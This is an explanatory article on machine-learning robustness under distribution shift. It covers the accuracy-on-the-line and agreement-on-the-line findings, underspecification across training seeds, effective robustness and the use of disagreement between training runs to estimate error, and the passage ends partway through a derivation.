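# Agreement-on-the-Line and Ensemble Disagreement: Measuring How Far Training Data Determines Behavior on Unseen Inputs

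## Background: classifiers, unseen inputs, accuracy and agreement

A neural network trained on labeled examples returns an answer for any input in the right format, including inputs quite unlike the examples. One network's answer does not reveal whether a second network trained on the same data would give a different one, so researchers train many networks on the same data and compare them on unfamiliar inputs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found in such comparisons that, on a suitable scale, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is often close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line.

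### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose an engineer trains five networks on correctly labeled photographs of cows and camels, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Each network is a classifier, a function that takes an input (here an image) and returns one label from a fixed list. A training run is one execution of the procedure that produces such a function. It starts with random numerical weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the labels. The random seed, a number that sets the computer's random number generator, determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Five runs with different seeds therefore produce different weights, even though the data and code are the same. All five networks label new photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand almost perfectly. The engineer then shows them a cow on sand, a combination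 absent from the training photographs.

A rule based on the animal gives "cow", while one based on the background gives "camel". Both rules fit every training photograph and pass any test made of similar photographs.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues popularized a version of this case in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their network fails on cows on sandy beaches because it has in effect classified green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. They call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The link between grass and cows is spurious in this sense, unlike the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow". In their version, the link between grass and cows varies from place to place. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, a training method could discount the link because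 of that variation. It could not do so if every cow in the training data stood on grass.

The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on real photographs of cows. The tagger's top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal.

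Photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand are in-distribution (ID) inputs for the five networks because they come from the same source as the training data. The photograph of a cow on sand is out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as a difference in the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. It gives the examples of a recommender system built on data from American users but offered in other countries, and a network trained on photographs that has to recognize paintings.

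Such shifts can more than double a classifier's error rate. Beery and colleagues trained a network to name the animals in pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The error rate was 19.06% on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% on pictures from nine new locations in the same region, with much the same mix of species. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate was still 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones, which suggests that the background was not the only cause. Cropping more than halved both error rates, but the ratio between them rose from about 2.2 to about 2.4.

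The same caution applies to newer tests. CounterAnimal is a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal on common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, is markedly less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, and takes this as evidence that CLIP relies partly on background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) disputes this inference because a fall in accuracy need not come from the background, and high accuracy does not prove that a model relies on the animal. Accuracy measures how often a model fails under a shift, but explaining the failures requires separate evidence.

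### Accuracy and agreement

Write h(x) for the label that a classifier h gives to an input x, and y for the true label. Let 1{·} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. For a distribution D, Baek and colleagues define

Acc(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ 1{h(x) = y} ]

Agr(h, h′) = Eₓ∼D [ 1{h(x) = h′(x)} ]

where E is the average over D. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is right. Agreement is the share on which two models give the same label, right or wrong, and disagreement is one minus agreement. In practice one replaces each average over D with an average over a finite sample.

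Unlike the formula for accuracy, the formula for agreement doesn't include the true label y. This matters because people usually lack labels after a shift. A hospital that installs a new scanner has plenty of new scans within days, but an expert has to read each one before anybody can compute a model's accuracy on them. With two models, the hospital can compute agreement on the unlabeled scans.

Two classifiers can agree on most inputs and both be wrong on most of them. For example, given ten photographs of cows on sand, one network might label three "cow" and seven "camel", while a second labels two of those same three "cow" and the other eight "camel". Their agreement is 90%, but their accuracies are 30% and 20%.

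Two models' accuracies loosely constrain how often they agree. If the models have accuracies a and b, they disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, so their agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. Both are right on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs, so their agreement is at least that. If both accuracies are 95%, agreement must be between 90% and 100%, while if both are 50%, it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Accurate models must therefore agree on most familiar inputs. On shifted inputs, where accuracy is lower, these bounds barely constrain agreement, so any regular relation between accuracy and agreement must come from something about the models or the data.

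### The probit scale

Studies of shift usually draw a scatter plot with one point per model, ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, and fit a straight line. Raw percentages are awkward for this because they stop at 0% and 100% and a line does not. The new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) give an example. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the fitted line was

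new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

The line fit the tested models well, and their original accuracies ranged from 83% to 98%. For a model with an original accuracy of 40%, it predicts a new accuracy of about −5%.

The usual remedy is to rescale both axes first, using the probit. The probit of a proportion p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). It is the point on the curve's horizontal axis that has a share p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so 50% becomes 0. One standard deviation above the center, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. By symmetry, 16% becomes about −1. The probit goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0% and to plus infinity as p approaches 100%, so a line on this scale never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

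Rescaling also changes which gains in accuracy count as equal. Going from 50% to 84% is a gain of 34 percentage points, and going from 84% to 97.7% is a gain of about 14, but each is one probit unit. This suits accuracy, where the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. If a shift lowers every model's accuracy by one probit unit, models at 97.7%, 84% and 50% fall to 84%, 50% and 16%, which are drops of about 14, 34 and 34 percentage points. Plotting accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it gives a curve on raw axes and a straight line with a slope of 1 on probit axes.

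The choice also has empirical support. Over ImageNet models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports a better fit from the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

with constants u and v than from a line on raw percentages. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.) Miller and colleagues likewise found their trends substantially more precise after rescaling, and the closely related logit transform served as well as the probit. The quality of a fit is commonly given as R², the share of the variation in the vertical values that the fitted line accounts for, so that 1 means every point lies on the line and values near 0 mean the line hardly helps.

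### Three questions about constraint

Saying that training data constrains a network's behavior on an unseen input can mean that another training run would give the same output, that every model that fits the data would give it, or that the output is the one people intended. For the cow on sand, the first claim could be true and the other two false. All five networks might output "camel", while a sixth model that fits the photographs equally well outputs "cow", the right answer.

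The easiest of these to test is whether repeated runs give the same output. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test images was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 points, yet pairs of these networks gave different labels on 16.0% of the images. On ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, they differed on 50.9%. A comparison of two methods based on a single run of each may therefore partly reflect the seeds, a problem that *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises for medical imaging.

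Showing that every model that fits the data would give a certain output is much harder, because nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset. For very simple models this list can be made, and D'Amour and colleagues work through an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Parameter pairs that fit the early counts equally well can forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. A fitting program that always starts its search from the same value of D will return the same forecast on every run, but because of that starting value rather than the case counts.

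Neural networks can show the same gap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the ε-optimal set as all the models in a given class whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. The related term "version space" refers to all the models in a class that fit the training data itself. When ε is small, models in the ε-optimal set make nearly identical predictions on data from the training distribution, so testing them on held-out data from that distribution cannot tell them apart. In the cow and camel example, one labeled picture of a cow in the desert can distinguish models that rely on the animal from models that rely on the background.

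Their experiment used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, with a training set in which every bird appeared on its matching background. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using a few labeled test images to pick the better of two such networks raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network had learned a rule that worked well across all groups. The researchers then trained two output layers on a shared network to fit the training labels while making statistically independent predictions on unlabeled pictures from the test distribution. Picking the better of those two gave 82.4%. This method also uses information from unlabeled pictures with mismatched backgrounds, but the result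 shows that a network trained on the same labels could learn a much better rule than ordinary repeated training had found.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) gives a likely reason. Gradient-based training, which adjusts weights step by step, favors simple rules, and this narrows the range of models that repeated runs reach. In practice, therefore, the data and the training procedure together constrain a model's behavior. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, where each shape's position in the training images also revealed its class. A fully connected network relied on position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions changed. A convolutional network trained on the same data could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters all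 over an image.

Whether an output is the intended one depends on what people wanted, which is not in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the star and moon task on familiar images, and that only a human expectation singles out shape. Data can even push every good model toward an unintended rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may carry a doctor's knowledge that is missing from the rest of the image, in which case the most accurate model on such data has to use it. Repeated runs would then agree, as would all the best-fitting models, but the rule would still fail on unmarked skin.

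Agreement directly measures only whether repeated runs give the same output. If two models fit the data equally well but label an input differently, the data did not determine the label, and at least one of the models is wrong. Agreement does not show that the data determined the label or that the label is correct. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a conservative check, which can expose a loose constraint but does not explore all the models that fit. In their ObjectNet results, average accuracy was 25.9% and average agreement was 49.1%, so on average, a pair of networks gave the same wrong label on at least 23% of the images. Experiments are needed to establish how much agreement can still indicate about correctness and about the models that training never reaches.

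## Accuracy on shifted inputs as a function of accuracy on familiar ones

Older theory gave only loose guarantees about accuracy after a shift. Write D for the distribution of familiar inputs and labels, D′ for the shifted one, and Acc_D(h) for the accuracy of model h on D. The classical results take the form

|Acc_D(h) − Acc_D′(h)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One choice for d is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. "The model is right" is such an event, so its probability can't change by more than d. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar inputs may have any accuracy from 60% to 100% on shifted ones.

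On a scatter plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, this bound allows models to lie anywhere in a wide band around the diagonal. As Miller and colleagues point out, such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when it forces the two accuracies to be nearly equal. In experiments, OOD accuracy was often far below ID accuracy and still highly predictable from it, which the bound does not account for.

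### Rebuilt test sets

An early case came from an attempt to measure overfitting. Researchers had compared models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and might have gradually tuned their designs to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested published models on new images that were collected from the original sources and labeled by following the original procedures as closely as possible.

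Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Newer models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if tuning had caused the drop. The line fitted to raw percentages for ImageNet had a slope of 1.11, and the CIFAR-10 line given earlier is steeper. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When it kept only the easiest images from its pool of ImageNet candidates, accuracy returned almost to the original level.

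The published accuracies show how well a line on probit axes works. A wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, fell from 95.9% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10. A random-features model, a much simpler method, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The probit line through these two points is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ 0.96 · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.40.

This line predicts 77.3% for an older convolutional network with an original accuracy of 88.5%, and the measured value was 77.5%. For the best model, with an original accuracy of 98.4%, it predicts 95.1%, and the measured value was 95.5%. The shift lowered the accuracy of each of these four models by about 0.45 probit units. Most of the steepness of the line on raw percentages therefore comes from the percentage scale.

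### Many models and many shifts

Miller and colleagues tested whether such lines also appear under other kinds of shift and for other kinds of model. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models independently on samples from D and plotted accuracy on D′ against accuracy on held-out data from D, using probit axes. The experiments involved more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations, many of them on copies saved partway through training. The table gives some of their fits.

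| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose position and orientation the model estimates | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
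| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, camera-trap pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite task is to sort images into 62 kinds of land or building use. Training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. The fit was about as close for accuracy in whichever of five world regions had the lowest accuracy, usually Africa, as for average accuracy.

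The low value for camera-trap models trained from scratch is hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. The metric, macro F1, combines false positives and false negatives into a score for each species and then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones, and many species have ten or fewer test pictures. Among models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the error bars of all but AlexNet, an early convolutional network, crossed the fitted line. The data are thus compatible with a line but don't establish a precise one.

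### Movement along the line

Most training choices change a model's accuracy without moving it off the line. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the depth of residual networks from 18 to 101 layers and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 10. They also tested networks after each of 350 passes through the data and trained others on random subsets as small as 1,000 of the 50,000 images. The resulting models lay close to the line fitted earlier, with an R² of 0.99 for each type of change. A network stopped halfway through training therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained model with the same ID accuracy.

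Nearest-neighbor classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as convolutional networks, as did random forests and logistic regression applied directly to pixels. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training images, and a kernel machine weighs an input's similarity to many training examples. These methods have little in common with a deep network beyond the training data, which suggests that the line depends mainly on the distributions of familiar and shifted inputs.

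The same reasoning applies to model size. Larger networks often lose less accuracy under a shift, and *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that grow gradually stronger, found that higher ID accuracy explained this improvement rather than parameter count. It used a partial correlation, which relates size to OOD accuracy after removing the effect of ID accuracy.

### Uses and limits of the prediction

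Where a line holds, a model's ID accuracy alone predicts its average accuracy on shifted inputs. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the first rebuilt test set, this prediction is within one percentage point for every model trained in the standard way, by minimizing average loss on D. If the line slopes upward, an engineer can choose the best model for the shifted data by picking the one with the highest ID accuracy.

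Predicting the accuracy itself also requires the slope and intercept, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes. Fitting them requires OOD accuracies for several models, and measuring those requires labels for shifted inputs. A hospital with a new scanner could label a few hundred scans, test ten models on them and fit a line, but it could use the same labels to estimate its own model's accuracy directly. The line saves effort only if the hospital later wants to predict an eleventh model's accuracy on the same scanner.

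The line also describes only averages. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that standard ImageNet models follow a line on ObjectNet with an R² of 0.95. Yet pairs of the networks that D'Amour and colleagues retrained disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet images, despite having almost identical ImageNet accuracy. A tight line is evidence that the training data constrains how often a model of a given ID accuracy fails after the shift, but the label the model gives to a particular input may still vary between training runs.

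### Shifts without a clear line

Camelyon17-WILDS is the most striking exception in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. The task is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains breast cancer. The training patches come from three hospitals, and the shifted test patches come from another hospital that stains and images its slides differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. The R² was 0.40, so ID accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing a model for a new hospital.

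Random variation between training runs does not explain this spread. R² was still only 0.39 after averaging each model's accuracy over ten seeds, and for networks pretrained on ImageNet it was only 0.05 before averaging. Randomly changing the colors of training patches to imitate differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, and averaging those models' accuracy over ten seeds raised it to 0.95. All the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether less accurate ones would follow the same trend.

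The test set may contribute to the spread on Camelyon17. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide resemble each other. To imitate this, the researchers built CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class. Part of the Camelyon17 spread might therefore disappear in a test with many more slides.

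Adding independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend, giving an R² of 0.44. When the researchers instead used noise with the same covariance as the images, so that its values varied together across pixels as the images' own values do, R² rose to 0.93, as their simple Gaussian model of the data had predicted.

The linear trend also depends on how researchers measure ID accuracy. An earlier version of iWildCam-WILDS randomly split pictures from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so some test pictures were nearly identical to training pictures. On that version, pretrained networks had similar, high ID scores but widely different OOD scores, so their points formed a nearly vertical streak instead of a sloping line.

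*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes another possible exception, for data that combine several sources with different proportions of each label. When those proportions changed, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not strongly correlate with worst-group accuracy on shifted data. This is weaker evidence than that from Camelyon17 because the comparison used five runs with different seeds. Such runs tend to have similar accuracy on familiar data, and a correlation is hard to detect over a narrow range.

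### Effective robustness

A new training method may raise OOD accuracy merely by raising ID accuracy. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues measure a model's vertical distance from the line. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model h is

ρ(h) = Acc_D′(h) − β(Acc_D(h)).

They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but the first loses much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 line calculated above would predict accuracies of about 66% and 80%, so the first model's effective robustness would be +9 points and the second's −4.

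A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Miller and colleagues describe how to produce such a model by replacing some of a classifier's answers with random labels. If half of the wide residual network's answers are random, its ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.9% to about 53%, and its OOD accuracy falls from 89.7% to about 50%. The line predicts 37% OOD accuracy for a model with 53% ID accuracy, so the effective robustness is about 13 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, which would be about −40 points here.

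Their study covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, and 86 of the models used a technique meant to increase robustness. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, meaning shifts between sets of unaltered images. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, were a partial exception. On a test of small changes between video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

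Only training on larger and more diverse data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the best models had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. A larger dataset alone was not enough, since a network trained on 300 million images had effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Pretraining on broad data

Pretraining a network means training it on another dataset, usually a large one, before training it further on D, which is called fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on the camera-trap pictures they followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps a network handle pictures from new cameras but helps less with satellite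 images, which are all taken from above.

CLIP showed a much larger effect. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, and it can classify ImageNet pictures without fine-tuning. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this smaller drop: the number of training images, their distribution, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function that trains CLIP to match images with captions.

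To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained a CLIP model on these images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The CLIP model fell roughly on the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions and the matching loss did not by themselves produce CLIP's robustness. The researchers attribute that robustness almost entirely to the more diverse distribution of web images.

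*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives language a larger role. Of the 15 models with the highest OOD accuracy in its comparison, 14 combined vision and language. The best reached 0.87, against 0.79 for the best self-supervised model with large-scale training data. But these figures are not adjusted for ID accuracy, and the models were not all trained on the same images. So unlike the experiment with Flickr captions, the comparison does not separate the effect of language from the effects of ID accuracy and the choice of images.

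Diverse training data can help a network with supposedly new kinds of image, either by teaching it features that carry over to them or by already containing them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested these explanations with drawings, paintings and other renditions. They estimated that at least 7.9% of a web collection of about 200 million images were renditions, and built a subset of 57 million natural images without them.

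A CLIP model trained only on the natural images averaged 21.98% on test sets of renditions, while a model trained on a random sample of the same size from the full collection averaged 40.66%. On natural photographs the two were almost equal, at 36.88% and 37.62%. CLIP's effective robustness on renditions thus came largely from training on renditions. On shifts between natural photographs, the model trained only on natural images kept the same effective robustness as models trained on the full collection, so renditions in the training data cannot explain that part of CLIP's advantage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general risk that a pretrained model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

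Recent results also show that the type of classifier, as well as its training data, can move a model off the line. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies generative classifiers, which model what inputs of each class look like and choose the class that best accounts for a given input. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a generative classifier trained from scratch had more effective robustness than an ordinary network pretrained on 1.2 million labeled ImageNet images. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, but extra data can't explain the generative classifier's advantage, because the ordinary network was the one that had it.

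Fang and colleagues note that earlier work found effective robustness shrinks almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP with a penalty that favors simpler functions raised accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets. The researchers also mixed networks' weights in varying proportions to trace a curve of ID against OOD accuracy. The penalty raised the entire curve without any additional training images.

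Broad pretraining has helped less with tabular data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models pretrained on large collections of real or synthetic tables could predict loan repayment, voter turnout and lead levels in children's blood. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data, and pretraining on real tables gave no extra robustness. With so few models and no reported R², the results are better evidence of a general trend than of a precise line. On the loan data, the two models that did best after the shift had only moderate scores on familiar data.

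In radiology, *nnFoundation* (2026) compares pretrained networks with the same networks trained from scratch, scoring them by how well the regions they predict overlap the correct ones. Averaged over seven pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, pretraining raised a convolutional network's ID score from 0.824 to 0.849 and its OOD score from 0.704 to 0.749. The larger OOD gain does not by itself show effective robustness, because on a line as steep as the raw CIFAR-10 one (slope 1.69), an ID gain of 0.025 would correspond to an OOD gain of about 0.042, close to the observed 0.045. Testing for effective robustness would require fitting a line to other models on the same scans and checking whether pretraining moved the network above it.

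## Disagreement between two training runs as an estimate of error

Predicting a model's accuracy from a fitted line requires labels for at least some shifted inputs. Researchers can also estimate error without such labels by training the same network twice and counting how often the two copies label new inputs differently. On inputs from the training distribution, this disagreement rate is often close to the error rate of either copy.

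Two networks that each err on 20% of inputs can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. A disagreement rate near 20% therefore does not follow from the definitions alone and must come from the way trained networks make mistakes.

### Separate training sets and shared ones

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained two copies of a classifier on non-overlapping random subsets of the training data, then compared the first copy's accuracy with the rate at which it agreed with the second. The two numbers were close for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They were also close for kernel machines, and for decision trees on 92 tasks from UCI, a public repository of datasets.

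In the experiments, agreement also stayed close to accuracy for inaccurate classifiers, where the two could have differed widely. Two networks with 50% accuracy on ten classes would agree on only about 28% of inputs if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. They would agree on far more than 50% if they tended to make the same mistakes.

Nakkiran and Bansal connect this to a broader property of classifiers that fit their training labels exactly. The labels such a classifier gives to new inputs resemble random draws from the true labels. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell animals from objects after relabeling 30% of the training cats as objects. The network then labeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. If a second network's labels resemble the true labels in this way, the first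 network should agree with the second about as often as it agrees with the true labels.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that estimating error from disagreement mostly doesn't require a second training set, which is expensive to label. They trained two copies of a network on the same data, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples. The copies disagreed about as often as each one erred on unseen inputs, although one might expect training on the same data to make them disagree much less.

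Their main experiments used variants of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The variants differed in width, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Training stopped when a network labeled every training image correctly. On CIFAR-10, disagreement and test error had an R² of 0.983 across variants when the two copies differed only in starting weights, and 0.941 when they differed only in data order. Part of this fit reflects the large difference between networks trained with and without augmentation. Among only the networks trained with augmentation, the R² for data order was 0.737.

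A separate experiment shows the size of the gap more clearly. It trained 100 copies of one network in each condition, using 10,000 training images.

| Dataset | What differed between copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
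| CIFAR-100 | Training images and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data order only | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Two runs disagree somewhat less when they share training data, so their disagreement underestimates the error by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on CIFAR-100. Using several pairs of runs makes the estimate more precise. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the average relative deviation between disagreement and error was 11.2% with one pair per setting and 3.4% with four.

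Disagreement can match error much less closely, even on familiar inputs. The ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues retrained had an average error of 24.1% but disagreed on only 16.0% of images. Standard ImageNet training usually stops before the network fits every training image, which may explain part of the difference. Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect a classifier's labels to resemble the true ones when the classifier has not fitted its training set.

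### The outcome distribution

The equality has a short derivation. Let p_k(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen training run yields a model that predicts class k on input x. If 30% of training runs label a photograph "cat", then p_cat(x) is 0.3 for that photograph. The probabilities for all the classes make up the outcome distribution for x.

Two independent runs both predict class k with probability p_k(x)², so they agree on x with probability Σ_k p_k(x)². A single run is right with probability p_y(x), where y is the true label. Averaging over inputs gives

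expected agreement = E[ Σ_k p_k(x)² ]

expected accuracy = E[ p_y(x) ].

Jiang and colleagues call it the generalization disagreement equality when the two are equal, or equivalently when expected disagreement equals expected error. They prove that the equality holds if the ensemble of all possible runs has a property they call class-aggregated calibration. For every value q between 0 and 1, this requires

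Σ_k P( y = k and p_k(x) = q ) = q · Σ_k P( p_k(x) = q ).

Calibration is defined over all pairs of an input and a class, so each CIFAR-10 image appears in ten pairs. For each pair, q is the share of training runs that choose that class for that input. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all pairs with the same q, the class is the true label in a fraction q of them. A stricter version, class-wise calibration, applies this test to each class separately. For example, among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% must be cats. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, individual classes deviated noticeably from calibration, but the deviations largely averaged out across classes.

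The proof groups these pairs by q. (If q varies continuously, integrals replace the sums over q.)

E[ p_y(x) ] = Σ_q q · Σ_k P( y = k and p_k(x) = q )

= Σ_q q² · Σ_k P( p_k(x) = q )

= E[ Σ_k p_k(x)² ].

The middle step uses calibration, and the others only rearrange terms. The argument does not depend on the type of model, the source of randomness or where the training data came from, but it requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the same inputs used to measure disagreement.

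Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simpler explanation, in which every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. Error and disagreement would then be equal on each individual input. They rejected this explanation because error exceeds disagreement on many inputs and falls below it on many others.

Calibration allows these differences to cancel. Suppose that in a two-class task, 90% of runs choose one label and 10% choose the other on each of many inputs. Two runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the ensemble is calibrated, the majority label is correct on 90% of these inputs. A single run has an error rate of 10% on those inputs and 90% on the rest, so its average error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, which is also 18%.

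### Errors that every run makes

The equality fails, for example, in a two-class task with 1,000 inputs where every run gets 700 right, the runs split evenly on each of another 200, and every run gets the last 100 wrong.

| Inputs | Share of runs that are right | Expected errors | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| **1,000** | | **200** | **100** |

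Accuracy is 80% and agreement is 90%, so using disagreement to estimate error would give 10% instead of 20%. The 200 split inputs contribute equally to error and disagreement. The whole gap comes from the 100 unanimous errors, which produce no disagreement no matter how often the network is retrained. These errors also violate calibration, because the unanimous label is correct on only 700 of 800 inputs.

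*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) connects the equality between disagreement and error to the standard division of error into bias and variance. If each prediction is written as a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, expected disagreement equals the variance between runs, and error equals half the expected squared distance from the true label's vector. That expected squared distance is the sum of squared bias and variance, so disagreement equals error exactly when average squared bias equals average variance. In the example, the variance is 0.1 and the squared bias is 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the unanimous errors.

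An exact match between error and disagreement does not rule out unanimous errors. With two classes, let s be the share of runs that are right on an input. Error exceeds disagreement there by

(1 − s) − 2s(1 − s) = (1 − s)(1 − 2s).

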